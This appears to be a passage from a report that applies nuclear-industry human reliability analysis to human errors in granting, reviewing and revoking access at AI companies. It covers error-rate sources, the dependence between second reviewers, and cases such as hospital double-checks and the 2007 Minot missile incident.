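### Separating the analyst from the method

Only one method at Halden had two teams using it, so the researchers could not tell whether the disagreements came from the methods or from the people applying them. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment designed to find out. Nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams per method, to predict how crews would perform in an American plant's training simulator. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew at work and interview the trainers.

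Only four crews took part in the study. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that all four failed at the hardest action, which was to stop the reactor's coolant pumps and start a backup pump after the seals lost their cooling. Three failed at the next hardest, and none failed at the other two.

Estimates from teams that used the same method were mostly within about a factor of ten of each other. Across all the methods, the estimates for most actions differed by a factor of 10 to 30. Agreeing on a single method therefore removes only some of the disagreement, because the instructions still leave analysts to decide things that affect the estimate, such as how finely to divide a task, how long each part takes, and whether to give credit for someone noticing the error in time. Some left out that credit because they preferred a cautious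 estimate. Analysts who interviewed the same trainers also came away with different impressions.

The two SPAR-H teams agreed less than the teams using the other methods, even though SPAR-H has only two starting rates and eight factors. Its instructions gave little guidance on how to study the task beforehand, so the teams had to decide that for themselves.

Some teams also estimated similar total error probabilities for different reasons. One thought the crew would probably misunderstand the situation, while another thought it would make a mistake in carrying out the response. Similarly, two analysts might agree that a reviewer approves 1% of improper requests, but one might blame confusing project names and the other a badly placed button, so they would recommend different fixes.

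Most teams ranked the actions correctly, and their estimates were closer together than those at Halden, though many again underestimated the error rate for the hardest action. The visit to the plant may have helped. Experience may also have helped, since some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results. Familiarity with the crews is another possible explanation, because some analysts had said at Halden that they understood American crews better than European ones. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

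The most awkward result for access control concerns the easiest action, responding to a standard burst tube with two to three hours available. Every team recognised that it was the easiest, yet their estimates spanned about three orders of magnitude, mainly because two estimates were far from the rest. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no shared idea of how often people fail when conditions are good. The crews' results could not show which estimates were right. All three crews that attempted the action succeeded, but that would happen about a third of the time even if the failure rate were 30%.

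A company that wants to know how often an experienced administrator forgets a routine revocation is asking for just this kind of baseline.

### Newer methods

The NRC hoped that IDHEAS would reduce this disagreement. In *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016) tested an early IDHEAS method, which differs from IDHEAS-ECA. Four teams of analysts took a two-day course and then estimated failure probabilities for five events. The people running the test made a fifth set of estimates.

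The estimates differed by about one order of magnitude for three of the events, by three for another, and again by two for the standard burst tube, which every team again called the easiest. For the two events that crews had already attempted in the American simulator, nearly all the predictions were inside the bounds from those runs. Those bounds were very wide because no crew had failed at either event.

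For an event with a misleading instrument, all five teams agreed on the main way the crew would fail. They estimated its probability by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about the conditions. The teams ended up on neighbouring branches, and two of them got an estimate about ten times lower than the other three. Sharp categories make an analysis easy to follow, but they can turn a slight disagreement about workload into a large difference in estimated risk.

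The analysts took about 38 hours per event on average and expected to need 16 to 24 with practice. At that rate, a company could analyse the six steps in its access procedure in three or four weeks of a team's time. With the same effort, it could probably write and send many test requests. The trial's results were preliminary and provided no strong evidence that different analysts would reach the same answer.

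No comparable blind test of IDHEAS-ECA seems to have appeared since the NRC published it in 2022. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA* that NRC staff began with the human error data they considered most relevant, mainly from nuclear plants, and filled the gaps by interpolation and engineering judgement. The staff then compared the results with published rankings of common errors and adjusted some of them to fit reported events. This should make the numbers more sensible, but those events can't also serve as an independent check on them. The NRC has since studied the errors that people made and corrected in simulator experiments, to give the method better data. This could also improve its predictions, but it wouldn't show how accurate they are.

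A thorough test would need many more observations than any of these studies had. To check a single probability of 0.003 in the THERP handbook to within about a factor of two, researchers would want to see around ten errors, which takes about 3,300 attempts, and the handbook has many such entries. *Validating THERP* (Shirley, Smidts and colleagues, 2015) used a pilot at Ohio State University to assess how large a full-scale validation of the method would have to be.

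## Where the error rates come from and whether they cover security work

Swain and his co-author H. E. Guttmann produced most of the numbers in the THERP handbook by adjusting figures from other kinds of work. Few came from counts of mistakes in nuclear plants. Researchers have since built several databases to improve on the handbook's numbers, mostly for nuclear plants. An analyst who uses any of these numbers for access control has to adjust them again, so it helps to know how much they have already been adjusted.

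### How the handbook got its numbers

In the 1980 draft, Sandia National Laboratories ranked the possible sources by how closely the work resembled that of a nuclear plant. From most to least similar, they were nuclear plants, plant simulators, process industries such as chemicals, similar jobs in other industries and the armed forces, studies of real tasks, and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks. The order by amount of data available was almost exactly the reverse.

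The error rate for reading a meter shows how the adjustments worked. In a British study, naval petty officers read dials from 30 inches away, a typical distance in a control room, and made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, a rate of 0.024. The researchers counted any reading off by more than one digit as an error, which is stricter than a plant usually needs. In a different study, errors had fallen by more than a factor of ten when the permitted margin doubled, so Swain and Guttmann divided 0.024 by ten. They then rounded the result up to 0.003 because some operators read from further away. Swain had already used 0.003 in the WASH-1400 study.

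Sixty errors are enough to estimate the petty officers' error rate to within about 25%. The adjustments changed that rate by a factor of eight, so most of the uncertainty in the final number comes from the judgement behind them. Other adjustments were larger. Because psychologists often make laboratory tasks artificially hard, two researchers cited by Swain and Guttmann multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 (a 125-fold reduction) to get rates for maintenance work.

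When they had no data to adjust, Swain and Guttmann asked two or three people who knew the task well for an estimate. They also relied on judgement in doubling the error rate for inexperienced staff on some tasks. For operators under extreme stress, they started from studies of airmen and soldiers. The rate was 0.15 in a study of Air Force crews. In an Army experiment, 8 of 24 soldiers who believed that artillery shells were landing near them panicked and fled, a rate of 0.33. Swain and Guttmann expected reactor operators to do worse than the airmen and better than the soldiers, and settled on 0.25. They wrote that until someone collected better data, "this kind of rationale is all we have".

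Swain and Guttmann also use 0.003 for tasks that have little to do with meters, as the starting rate for picking the wrong control from a row of identical ones and for skipping a step in a written procedure. They based the rate for skipped steps on industrial experience, inspection records and field studies. They call 0.003 the general error probability for people working under the right amount of pressure. Boring puts the usual starting rates for skilled actions between 0.001 and 0.01, and 0.003 is about the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who uses it for an administrator skipping a name on a list is therefore assuming ordinary care at an ordinary task, without evidence specific to revocation.

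Two other figures in the draft are relevant to access control. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that staff ignore a plant procedure at 0.01, but they left out people who habitually break the rules because they assumed a plant would not tolerate them. The figure therefore doesn't cover two engineers who always approve each other's requests without reading them. Swain and Guttmann also estimated, from watching people in several industries, that workers use checklists properly only half the time. Some reviewers of the draft thought this estimate was too optimistic.

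The draft gives no figure for errors of judgement, because Swain and Guttmann said they were unable to estimate them. Deciding whether someone's reasons for wanting access are good enough is a task that requires judgement.

### From a box of file cards to a public database

Rigby (1967), in *The Sandia Human Error Rate Bank (SHERB)*, described Sandia's error rate bank as a few file cards in a small box. Each card recorded a task, a type of error, the number of opportunities for error and the working conditions. Sandia had paid the University of New Mexico to have psychology students search the literature for error rates, and about 3,000 papers were on microfilm with their data not yet extracted.

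The sample card covers electrical connectors in nuclear weapons. Inspectors examined 12,587 of them in 1960 and 1961 and found 51 with bent pins, missing parts or other defects, a rate of 0.004. The card is useful because the total number of connectors is known. Rigby called data without a good denominator "essentially useless", except for showing what can go wrong.

He admitted that people wanted the numbers anyway because almost everyone would listen once there were figures, though usually "no one is really concerned with the accuracy of our figures". A security team that presents an error rate to its executives may well have the same experience.

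The connector rate includes only errors that were still there at inspection. If a worker bent a pin but noticed and replaced it, the inspectors never knew. THERP's starting rates include every error, even those that people correct at once. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who starts a car three times a day and tries the key upside down about once a month, an error rate of about 0.01, but always corrects the mistake. An audit of access lists, like the weapons inspection, finds only errors that nobody corrected. A company that compares its audit with THERP's starting rate will therefore seem to do better than predicted even if the prediction is right.

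The same difficulty arose when the NRC considered using plants' reports of unusual events. In an earlier attempt, researchers counted the errors reported over 25 months and divided by the number of months the plants had been operating. The resulting rate, in errors per plant per month, shows which kinds of error plants report most often but not how likely each kind is on a single occasion. Even when operators are known to do a task every day, the reports leave out errors that someone caught in time.

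The NRC decided it needed its own data bank. According to the NRC's *Human-reliability data bank for nuclear power plant operations*, Sandia hired a contractor to review existing data banks and design the new one. By the end of 1990 the NRC had NUCLARR, a database that ran on a personal computer. Reece, Gertman and colleagues (1990), in *Nuclear Computerized Library for Assessing Reactor Reliability (NUCLARR)*, list 1,212 records of human error probabilities, sorted by plant system, component and control. The records separate omissions from wrong actions, and errors that someone had a chance to correct from errors where no correction was considered. Outsiders could read the records in print or request the software on diskette.

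Some of the 1,212 records contain error counts calculated from estimates. When a source gave only an estimate with upper and lower bounds, the software calculated how many errors and opportunities would have produced them. For example, if an expert estimated a rate of 0.01, with a range from 0.004 to 0.02, the record could show five errors in 500 attempts, because those counts would give about the same figures. Nobody would have observed any of those attempts, so an analyst who pooled the record with real counts would be giving one expert's opinion the weight of 500 observations.

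Kirwan, Martin and colleagues (1990) called valid error data "remarkably elusive" in *Human Error Data Collection and Data Generation*. They built a small database from incident records at Britain's Sellafield nuclear site. Unusually, these records noted the conditions that contributed to each incident. British researchers later assembled CORE-DATA, a computerised collection of error probabilities from several industries. But in 2005 the NRC reported that databases still held only a few events of interest and that analysts relied on "considerable judgment" to fill the gap.

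### Simulators and borrowed experiments

Trainers know what each simulator exercise required the crew to do, so they can count successes as well as failures, which provides the denominator for an error rate. The NRC's SACADA database records how operators perform in simulator training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's HuREX does similar work in Korea. Both cover the whole range of work in a real control room, but that work consists of watching a reactor and responding to it, which limits their use for access control.

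Qualified crews also make few mistakes, so data on their errors accumulate slowly. Idaho National Laboratory tried to get around this problem with SHEEP, a programme of experiments on simplified simulators. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe SHEEP data from 36 professional operators and 36 students. The professionals rarely made mistakes on such simple equipment, so Yang and Park used only the students' errors, from a reactor start-up exercise. They had 12 to 16 trials for each pair of steps they studied.

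The students failed between 6% and 33% of the time on the steps that mattered for Yang and Park's analysis. Yang and Park also needed the probability of an error that no earlier error had influenced. They could not get this from the experiment, so they used SPAR-H's starting rate of 0.001, which is 60 to 330 times lower than the failure rates they had observed. Part of the gap must come from using students and from errors that led to other errors, but nobody can tell from these data how much. An AI company that tested students on a mock access-review tool would collect errors quickly, but it would have the same problem converting them into a rate for its own staff.

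The largest compilation is *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, which presents the data behind IDHEAS-ECA in 27 public tables, current as of 2019. The data come from nuclear plants and simulators, operations in other fields such as air traffic control, laboratory experiments, expert judgement, and statistics from which a rate has to be inferred. For each error rate, the NRC's staff recorded the task, the conditions and which of the method's five mental functions had failed. They warn that nobody has independently verified the entries in the draft, and they advise analysts to check the data before using them.

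Some of the entries are rates from real work. Maintenance workers in German nuclear plants made an error once in 490 times when operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions, once in 36 when reassembling components, once in 33 when connecting a test cable, and once in 7 when moving fuel assemblies. These tasks are all maintenance, yet the highest error rate is 70 times the lowest. "Administration" would be just as broad a category for access control, since the error rates for removing an account and for setting the limits of a test environment may differ as much.

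Other entries come from work much less like access control. When air traffic controllers gave pilots five pieces of information in one transmission, the pilots made errors in 3.6% of the messages they read back. The error rate was 11% with 11 pieces, 32% with 17, and above 50% with more than 20. An access request that lists 17 permissions is probably also harder to judge than one that lists five. But the pilots had to remember a message they heard once, whereas a reviewer can reread the request, so a company can learn little about its reviewers from the 32% figure.

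Ratios may survive the move better than rates. Swain and Guttmann often used laboratory data this way, taking from an experiment how much worse people did in bad conditions and ignoring how often they failed overall. IDHEAS-ECA uses most of its data like this too. An experiment with car drivers that Xing and colleagues cite can also help to settle how to combine two bad conditions, the point on which HEART and IDHEAS-ECA differ:

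| | Experienced drivers | Inexperienced drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | 12% | 21% |
| Complex task | 25% | 32% |

Inexperience alone added 9 percentage points and complexity alone added 13. If the two effects add up, as IDHEAS-ECA assumes, inexperienced drivers should fail at the complex task 34% of the time. If they multiply, as in HEART, the rate should be 12% × (21/12) × (25/12), or 44%. The observed 32% is much closer to the additive prediction. Xing and colleagues found the same tendency in a small set of other studies, though they caution that no single rule fits every combination. HEART may therefore overstate the risk for a reviewer who is both new and overloaded.

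### HEART applied to security incidents

The most direct attempt to use HRA for information security is *HEART-IS* (Evans, He and colleagues, 2018), from De Montfort University. It matched the cause of each security incident reported at one private company over twelve months to one of HEART's error-producing conditions, after small changes in wording. However, HEART's error probabilities did not match the number of incidents the company had recorded.

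In *Evaluating information security core human error causes (IS-CHEC) technique in public sector* (2019), Evans, He and colleagues repeated the exercise with a revised method called IS-CHEC. They again used twelve months of incidents, from a public body that provides healthcare. The causes fitted the incidents, but the probabilities again did not. The most common causes were too little time to detect and correct an error, no obvious way to reverse an unintended action, and repetitive work.

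These causes suggest practical remedies for access control. For instance, a company could wait ten minutes after each approval before opening access, so that a reviewer who clicks on the wrong request can cancel it. But matching incidents to HEART's conditions is a weak test of HEART, because there are 38 conditions, many of them broad, and most incidents would probably fit at least one.

*Real-Time Information Security Incident Management* (Evans, He and colleagues, 2019) describes how two healthcare organisations, one with about 2,000 employees and one with about 1,100, used IS-CHEC as incidents came in and discussed the results at monthly meetings for a year. The number of incidents varied, but human error caused most of them throughout. Both organisations used the technique, so there was no comparison group, and it is hard to say whether it reduced errors.

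Few other researchers were studying the subject. In January 2019 the team searched for articles published that year on information security or cyber security. Of the 257 relevant articles, six dealt with unintentional human error, and only one was mainly about it. The search covered less than a month of publications, so the exact share is unreliable.

### Why incident logs do not give error rates

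The mismatch between HEART's probabilities and the recorded incidents has several possible explanations. The expected number of incidents in a log is:

incidents = n × p × r

Here n is the number of times people did the task, p is the error probability, and r is the chance that someone notices and reports an error. A log contains only the product. Suppose a company's log shows two late revocations in a year when 400 permissions were due to end. The error rate is 0.5% if staff notice and report every late revocation, and 5% if they report one in ten.

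In *Analysis of published public sector information security incidents and breaches*, Evans, He and colleagues give figures that show how large the gap can be. They sorted the 148 most serious data incidents that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) published for one quarter of 2017. Human error caused 124 of them, including 42 posting errors and 31 emailing errors. They classed posting as routine, rapid work, for which HEART's nominal error probability is 0.02, and emailing as a completely familiar, highly practised task, for which it is 0.0004.

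If those probabilities were right and every error had become a serious incident, NHS staff would have posted only 42/0.02 = 2,100 items and sent 31/0.0004 = 77,500 emails in the quarter. The health service employs more than a million people, so the real numbers must have been far higher. Either HEART's probabilities are far too high for this work or very few errors become serious incidents. Most misdirected letters are harmless, so the second explanation is certainly true to some extent, but the data are not enough to tell whether the first is also true.

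Only one of the 124 errors happened while someone was configuring a system, and none while someone was administering one. These counts don't show that administrators are careful, because there are fewer administrators than people who send letters, and their errors are harder to notice. The wrong recipient of a letter may well report the mistake, while nobody complains about a permission that should have ended last month.

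An attacker may eventually use that permission, but the theft could still be logged without any link to the error. Evans and colleagues also sorted 815 incidents from Britain's data protection regulator by how likely each category was to involve human error. They rated cyber incidents as unlikely to involve it because these usually involve malice. A theft through an account that an administrator forgot to close would probably be in that category. Sorting logs this way will undercount the errors that matter most for protecting model weights.

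### Turning a snapshot into a rate

Security teams can easily measure how many accounts should have been closed, or how many folders are open to the internet, on the day of a scan. Such a snapshot is not an error rate, but for revocation a company can work backwards from it. As in the earlier example with 1,000 permissions, the number of stale permissions on a typical day (S) is the number due to end each year (N), times the share that administrators miss (p), times the years that each missed one stays active on average (D). Therefore:

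p = S / (N × D)

Suppose that 400 permissions are due to end each year and a scan finds five stale ones. The error rate depends on how long stale permissions survive:

| How the company finds stale permissions | How long they last | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough review every three months | 1.5 months on average | 5 / (400 × 0.125) = 10% |
| A thorough review every year | 6 months on average | 5 / (400 × 0.5) = 2.5% |
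| No review since the company began three years ago | All are still there | 5 / (400 × 3) = 0.4% |

A survey that reports only the share of stale accounts at each company could rank the companies' error rates in the wrong order. The company whose administrators most often forget to remove accounts may still have the fewest stale ones if it reviews its access lists most often.

Misconfiguration has the same problem, and the opportunities for error are harder to count. A scan might find 12 of 3,000 folders wrongly open. If staff set up each folder once and never changed it, the error rate is 0.4% per set-up. If they changed each folder's settings ten times and any error stayed in place, the rate is about 0.04% per change. If a program closes wrongly open folders within an hour, the scan will find almost none, however often people make the error. To calculate a rate, the company needs the log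 of changes, including those the program reversed.

For access reviews, a common figure is the share of permissions that managers confirm, which is a poor measure of their errors. A manager who confirms 98 permissions out of 100 made no mistake if the other two were the only ones out of date. If five were out of date, including those two, the manager missed three, an error rate of 60%. As with approvals, the company needs an audit or seeded errors to know how many permissions were out of date.

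### Which steps of model access have a usable rate

The HRA collections include tasks similar to a few of the steps in granting and ending access to a model, but nothing similar to others. The table lists the steps roughly from best covered to worst.

| Step | Closest figure | Could a company use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | 0.003 for skipping a step in a written procedure (Sandia National Laboratories) | As a rough starting rate, if a written list prompts each removal |
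| Second approval | THERP's table for checkers who miss someone else's error | For ranking at most, since those checkers inspect plant work and not other people's reasons |
| Periodic review | Workers use checklists properly half the time (Sandia National Laboratories) | As a warning only, since it does not give the share of stale permissions that a reviewer misses |
| Configuration | 0.004 for a defective connector (Rigby), 0.03 for connecting a test cable (Xing and colleagues), 0.16 if classed as a complex task in HEART (Evans and colleagues) | No, because the figures differ by a factor of 40 and the first two are for physical work |
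| Granting | HEART's 0.003 or 0.02, depending on the task type | No, because neither task type involves judging someone's reasons |
| Vetting | No close match | No |

Even for revocation, the estimates differ. Evans and colleagues class administering a system as a fairly simple task that people do quickly or with too little attention. HEART's nominal error probability for such tasks is 0.09. At 400 revocations a year, that gives 36 misses, compared with 5.6 from the earlier THERP-style calculation. A company could find out which is closer by checking 100 past revocations against their due dates. It should find about nine misses if the HEART figure is right and one or two if the THERP-style figure is.

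## Whether checks fail together and weaken over time

A common remedy for human error is to have a second person check the work. Suppose each of two reviewers approves an improper request with probability 0.0084, the lower of the earlier HEART estimates. If they fail independently, the probability that both approve it is 0.0084 × 0.0084, or about 0.00007. With 20 improper requests a year, the chance of at least one wrong grant would fall from about 16% to 0.14%. But reviewers tend to read the same form, use the same staff directory and trust each other, so a request that fools one is more likely than usual to fool the other. Checks can also weaken as habits change, and one that works when the company introduces it may have stopped working two years later.

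### THERP's equations for a second failure

HRA analysts call the link between two failures dependence. In THERP, N is the probability that the second reviewer would wrongly approve a request if the first reviewer's mistake had no influence. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, mainly by how close the two tasks are in function, place and time. Each level has an equation that uses N to calculate the chance that the second reviewer fails once the first has failed.

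| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer also fails | With N = 0.0084 | Chance of at least one wrong grant in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.0084 | 0.14% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.058 | 1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 2.5% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 8% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 16% |

Yang and Park show that all five equations are versions of one formula:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a) × N

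The weight a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. In effect, the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in a fraction a of cases and judges the rest independently.

When a is much larger than N, the second reviewer's own skill has little effect on the result. If training cut that reviewer's error rate to a tenth, the yearly chance of a wrong grant at moderate dependence would fall only from 2.5% to 2.4%. Halving a would cut it to 1.3%. A company would therefore gain more from making the two reviews more independent than from improving the second one.

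A second reviewer can be worth the money even if their errors depend heavily on the first reviewer's. If each wrong approval costs $1 million, a single reviewer's mistakes cost an expected 20 × 0.0084 × $1 million = $168,000 a year. At high dependence, the second reviewer prevents about half of that loss and costs $20,000. The company would lose money only if the second reviewer approved more than 88% of the improper requests that got past the first.

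Dependence between safeguards raises the rate of complete failure by a larger factor in longer chains. In the earlier example, three safeguards that each fail once in 46 times would all fail together about once in 100,000 times if they were independent. With moderate dependence between each safeguard and the one before it, they would all fail about once in 1,800 times. At 1,000 occasions a year, the chance of at least one complete failure in a year would be 43% instead of 1%.

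### Two reviewers who never speak

Reviewers can fail together without influencing each other at all. In the earlier example, a reviewer approved half of the improper requests for which the directory was out of date (5% of them) and 0.1% of the rest, an average of 0.026. Suppose that two such reviewers work in different cities and never see each other's decisions, but use the same directory. The chance that both approve an improper request is:

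0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125

Squaring the average error rate would have given 0.0007, nearly 19 times too low. In THERP's terms, a is about 47%, close to high dependence, although an analyst who considered only the distance and contact between the reviewers might have chosen zero dependence.

The NRC calls this cognitive dependency, meaning that whatever caused the first error in someone's thinking is likely to affect the next task too. A second reviewer who checked payroll records instead of the directory would not share that cause. If the payroll records were wrong as often as the directory, but for unrelated requests, the chance that both reviewers fail would drop back to 0.0007.

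### How well the equations hold up

THERP's weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented basis. Its handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. In July 2026 Yang and Park published a first attempt at re-estimating them, using student operators' errors from the SHEEP experiments. For each pair of steps, they counted how many of the students who failed the earlier step also failed the later one, then solved THERP's formula for the weight.

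The eight listed pairs have values of a from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each value depends on only one or two students who failed at both steps, and one of the two values of 100% comes from a single student. The list also includes no pairs with a value of zero, where nobody failed at both steps, so it can't show how strong dependence usually is.

The values also depend on the baseline error rate of 0.1%, which Yang and Park took from SPAR-H. In one pair of steps, about half of the students who failed the earlier step also failed the later one, so they calculated a value of 53% for a. But a third of all students failed the later step, and using that rate as the baseline would lower a to about 30%. The true value is probably between the two, since the overall failure rate already includes the effect of earlier errors.

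The Halden simulator study is evidence that the equations can also overstate dependence. All seven crews that missed the first deadline for bleed and feed started it within the next 25 minutes, though one took 24 minutes. At high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of all seven succeeding would have been less than 1%. At moderate dependence, that chance would have been up to 34%, so the result is strong evidence only against high dependence.

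Most teams of analysts had used equations based on THERP's, and many of their estimates were too high. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, no team considered that a failure might make the next one less likely, because standard practice allows only for the opposite. The NRC concluded that the crews recovered because they had more time, the false level readings had become flat lines that no longer looked believable, and they no longer had to work on restoring the water supply at the same time.

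A second approver who reads the same form a few minutes later has none of these advantages. Someone who reads a list the next morning of everyone who gained access overnight may have all three, because the launch is over and the list shows a name that doesn't belong. The two checks need different estimates, even if the same person does both. The NRC's newer guidance, IDHEAS-DEP, reflects this by having analysts first identify what relationship between the failures could cause dependence, and only then estimate how strong the dependence is.

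### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared each dose with the patient's records.

Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Nurses followed the policy nearly every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result. An approver who sees "approved by J. Lee" above a request has also been primed.

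The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so there may have been no benefit. If the second nurses had caught half of their colleagues' errors, as high dependence implies, the odds should have been at least 50% lower. Dependence may therefore have been stronger than that. However, only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, nurses may have skipped the check on the simplest doses, and some errors may have happened after the check.

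For the other 1,577 doses, a second check was optional. Nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. When a check is optional, people may ask for one because they have a real doubt, and the colleague may look harder as a result. More careful nurses may also ask more often, and might have made fewer errors anyway.

Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. At that speed, a second approver would spend about 43 hours a year checking 400 access requests, so the time required is a weaker objection for an AI company than for a hospital.

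Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or rush double checks. In the observations they cite, nurses carried out between roughly half and nearly all of the required checks. Nurses skipped checks when they were short of time, when no colleague was free, or when the risk seemed low. Junior nurses could be reluctant to question a senior colleague, and two checkers could each leave the responsibility to the other. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a record of a second check does not show whether it was independent. Similarly, an access log with two approvals for every grant does not show which row of the dependence table applies.

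They recommend requiring double-checks mainly in higher-risk situations. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. This probably does not contradict the recommendation. Units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from units that checked everything, and checking some drugs can hardly be worse than checking none. It is more likely that units with frequent errors had introduced checks for their riskiest drugs.

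A company can measure dependence between its own approvers by sending the second approver improper test requests that already carry a first approval and counting how many get through. Five refusals in a row would be enough to reject high dependence at the usual 95% level, and 19 to reject moderate dependence. Waiting for the first approver to make real mistakes would take far longer. The test requests should resemble ones that have fooled a first approver before.

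### Errors that survive one review after another

Companies review their access lists to catch latent failures such as stale permissions. In the earlier example, ten of these failures arose each year, and a flawless review every three months caught them after an average of six weeks, so about one existed on a typical day.

Now suppose a manager notices only half of the stale permissions at each review. If the misses are random, a stale permission on average survives one review and lasts four and a half months, so nearly four would be active on a typical day. But a manager who confirmed a permission in March will probably confirm it again in June for the same reason. Suppose half of the stale permissions belong to people who still look like members of the team, and the manager always confirms those. Five a year would then stay active indefinitely, and after three years about 16 stale permissions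 would be active.

A manager can catch half of the new stale permissions whether the reviews fail independently or together, so one review can't show which is happening, but an outside audit can if it records how old the stale permissions are. If several have survived five or six reviews, the reviews are failing together, and holding them more often will not help. The company could instead rotate the reviewers, or let each permission lapse unless someone gives a new reason for it.

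### How skipped steps become normal

Checks can also weaken because people learn that skipping them is usually harmless. If 5% of requests are improper, someone who approves every request without reading it is still right 19 times out of 20. Most of the wrong approvals cause no visible harm, while the time saved is obvious every day, so a check can lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it.

The two approvers' joint error rate can then rise from a value near the top of the dependence table to the value at the bottom without any change in the log. A company that tested its approvers only once, in the first month, would still be quoting the old rate. It could repeat the 19 test requests every few months and watch for approvals that take only a few seconds or an approver who has not refused anything in a year.

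The best-documented case of this kind comes from the handling of nuclear weapons, where the rules are much stricter than at any AI company. On 29 and 30 August 2007, Air Force personnel at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed. The crew flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force failure to maintain nuclear weapons accountability*.

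Air Force procedure required four groups to check the missiles' payload before the flight, but the groups did not follow it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Staff had once used orange cones and several placards to distinguish nuclear from non-nuclear missiles, but by 2007 they were using a single sheet of paper. Air Force investigators described an "erosion of adherence" to nuclear procedures and blamed training, discipline, supervision and leadership.

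If the four groups had each skipped their check independently one time in 100, all four would have skipped it once in 100 million flights. It is far more likely that they had a common cause. Suppose that q is the chance that a unit has stopped taking its checks seriously, in which case all of them fail, and p is the chance that a check fails otherwise. With n checks:

P(all fail) = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

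If q is 1 in 1,000 and p is 1 in 100, two checks both fail about 1.1 times in 1,000, and four checks all fail about once in 1,000. The third and fourth checks add almost nothing because the chance that every check fails can never be lower than q. To do better, the base would have had to reduce q, for instance by having outsiders inspect the work without warning.

The Minot incident can't provide a value for q. It is a single case that people studied because it went wrong. The published accounts don't give the number of flights on which staff skipped checks but the payload was right, and those flights would have looked like successes. The incident was the first known flight of its kind over the United States in nearly 40 years, so a risk estimate based on past accidents would have seemed reassuring the day before.

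An error can also last much longer than 36 hours. In late 2006 the military mistakenly shipped classified missile components, and the Department of Defense did not discover the mistake until March 2008. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012) assesses two failures, including this one. Both happened in an organisation that counts its weapons and knows where each should be. A company that keeps a less exact list of who should have access may take longer to discover an error.

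### Whether more checks can reduce protection

Adding checks after a failure like Minot may backfire. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued against adding protection automatically in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which he wrote when experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three ways in which extra protection can backfire. Each addition can introduce a fault that brings down the whole system, as when an extra guard is working for the attackers. People may shirk when they know that others are on duty. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

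Sagan illustrates his argument about shirking with one guard who is 75% effective, and assumes that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) compared this with drops of 15% or 5% of the current value for each extra guard. The table applies the same assumptions to reviewers and shows the chance that at least one stops an improper request.

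| Reviewers | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two reviewers do better than one under all three assumptions, so this model gives no reason to avoid adding a second approver. The assumptions give different results for the third and later reviewers. Bunn found the percentage versions more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards become useless. He also noted that there were no public data on how strong shirking is. He suggested measuring it in mock attacks, though guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk.

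The table leaves out dependence between approvers, which can make a second approver useless. Suppose that a reviewer relaxes on learning that a colleague will check every decision, and the reviewer's error rate doubles from 0.0084 to 0.0168. If the colleague relaxes equally and dependence is high, the two together approve 0.0168 × 0.508, or 0.0085, of the improper requests, which is slightly worse than one attentive reviewer. A doubling is plausible, since a modest shortage of time has the same effect in HEART.

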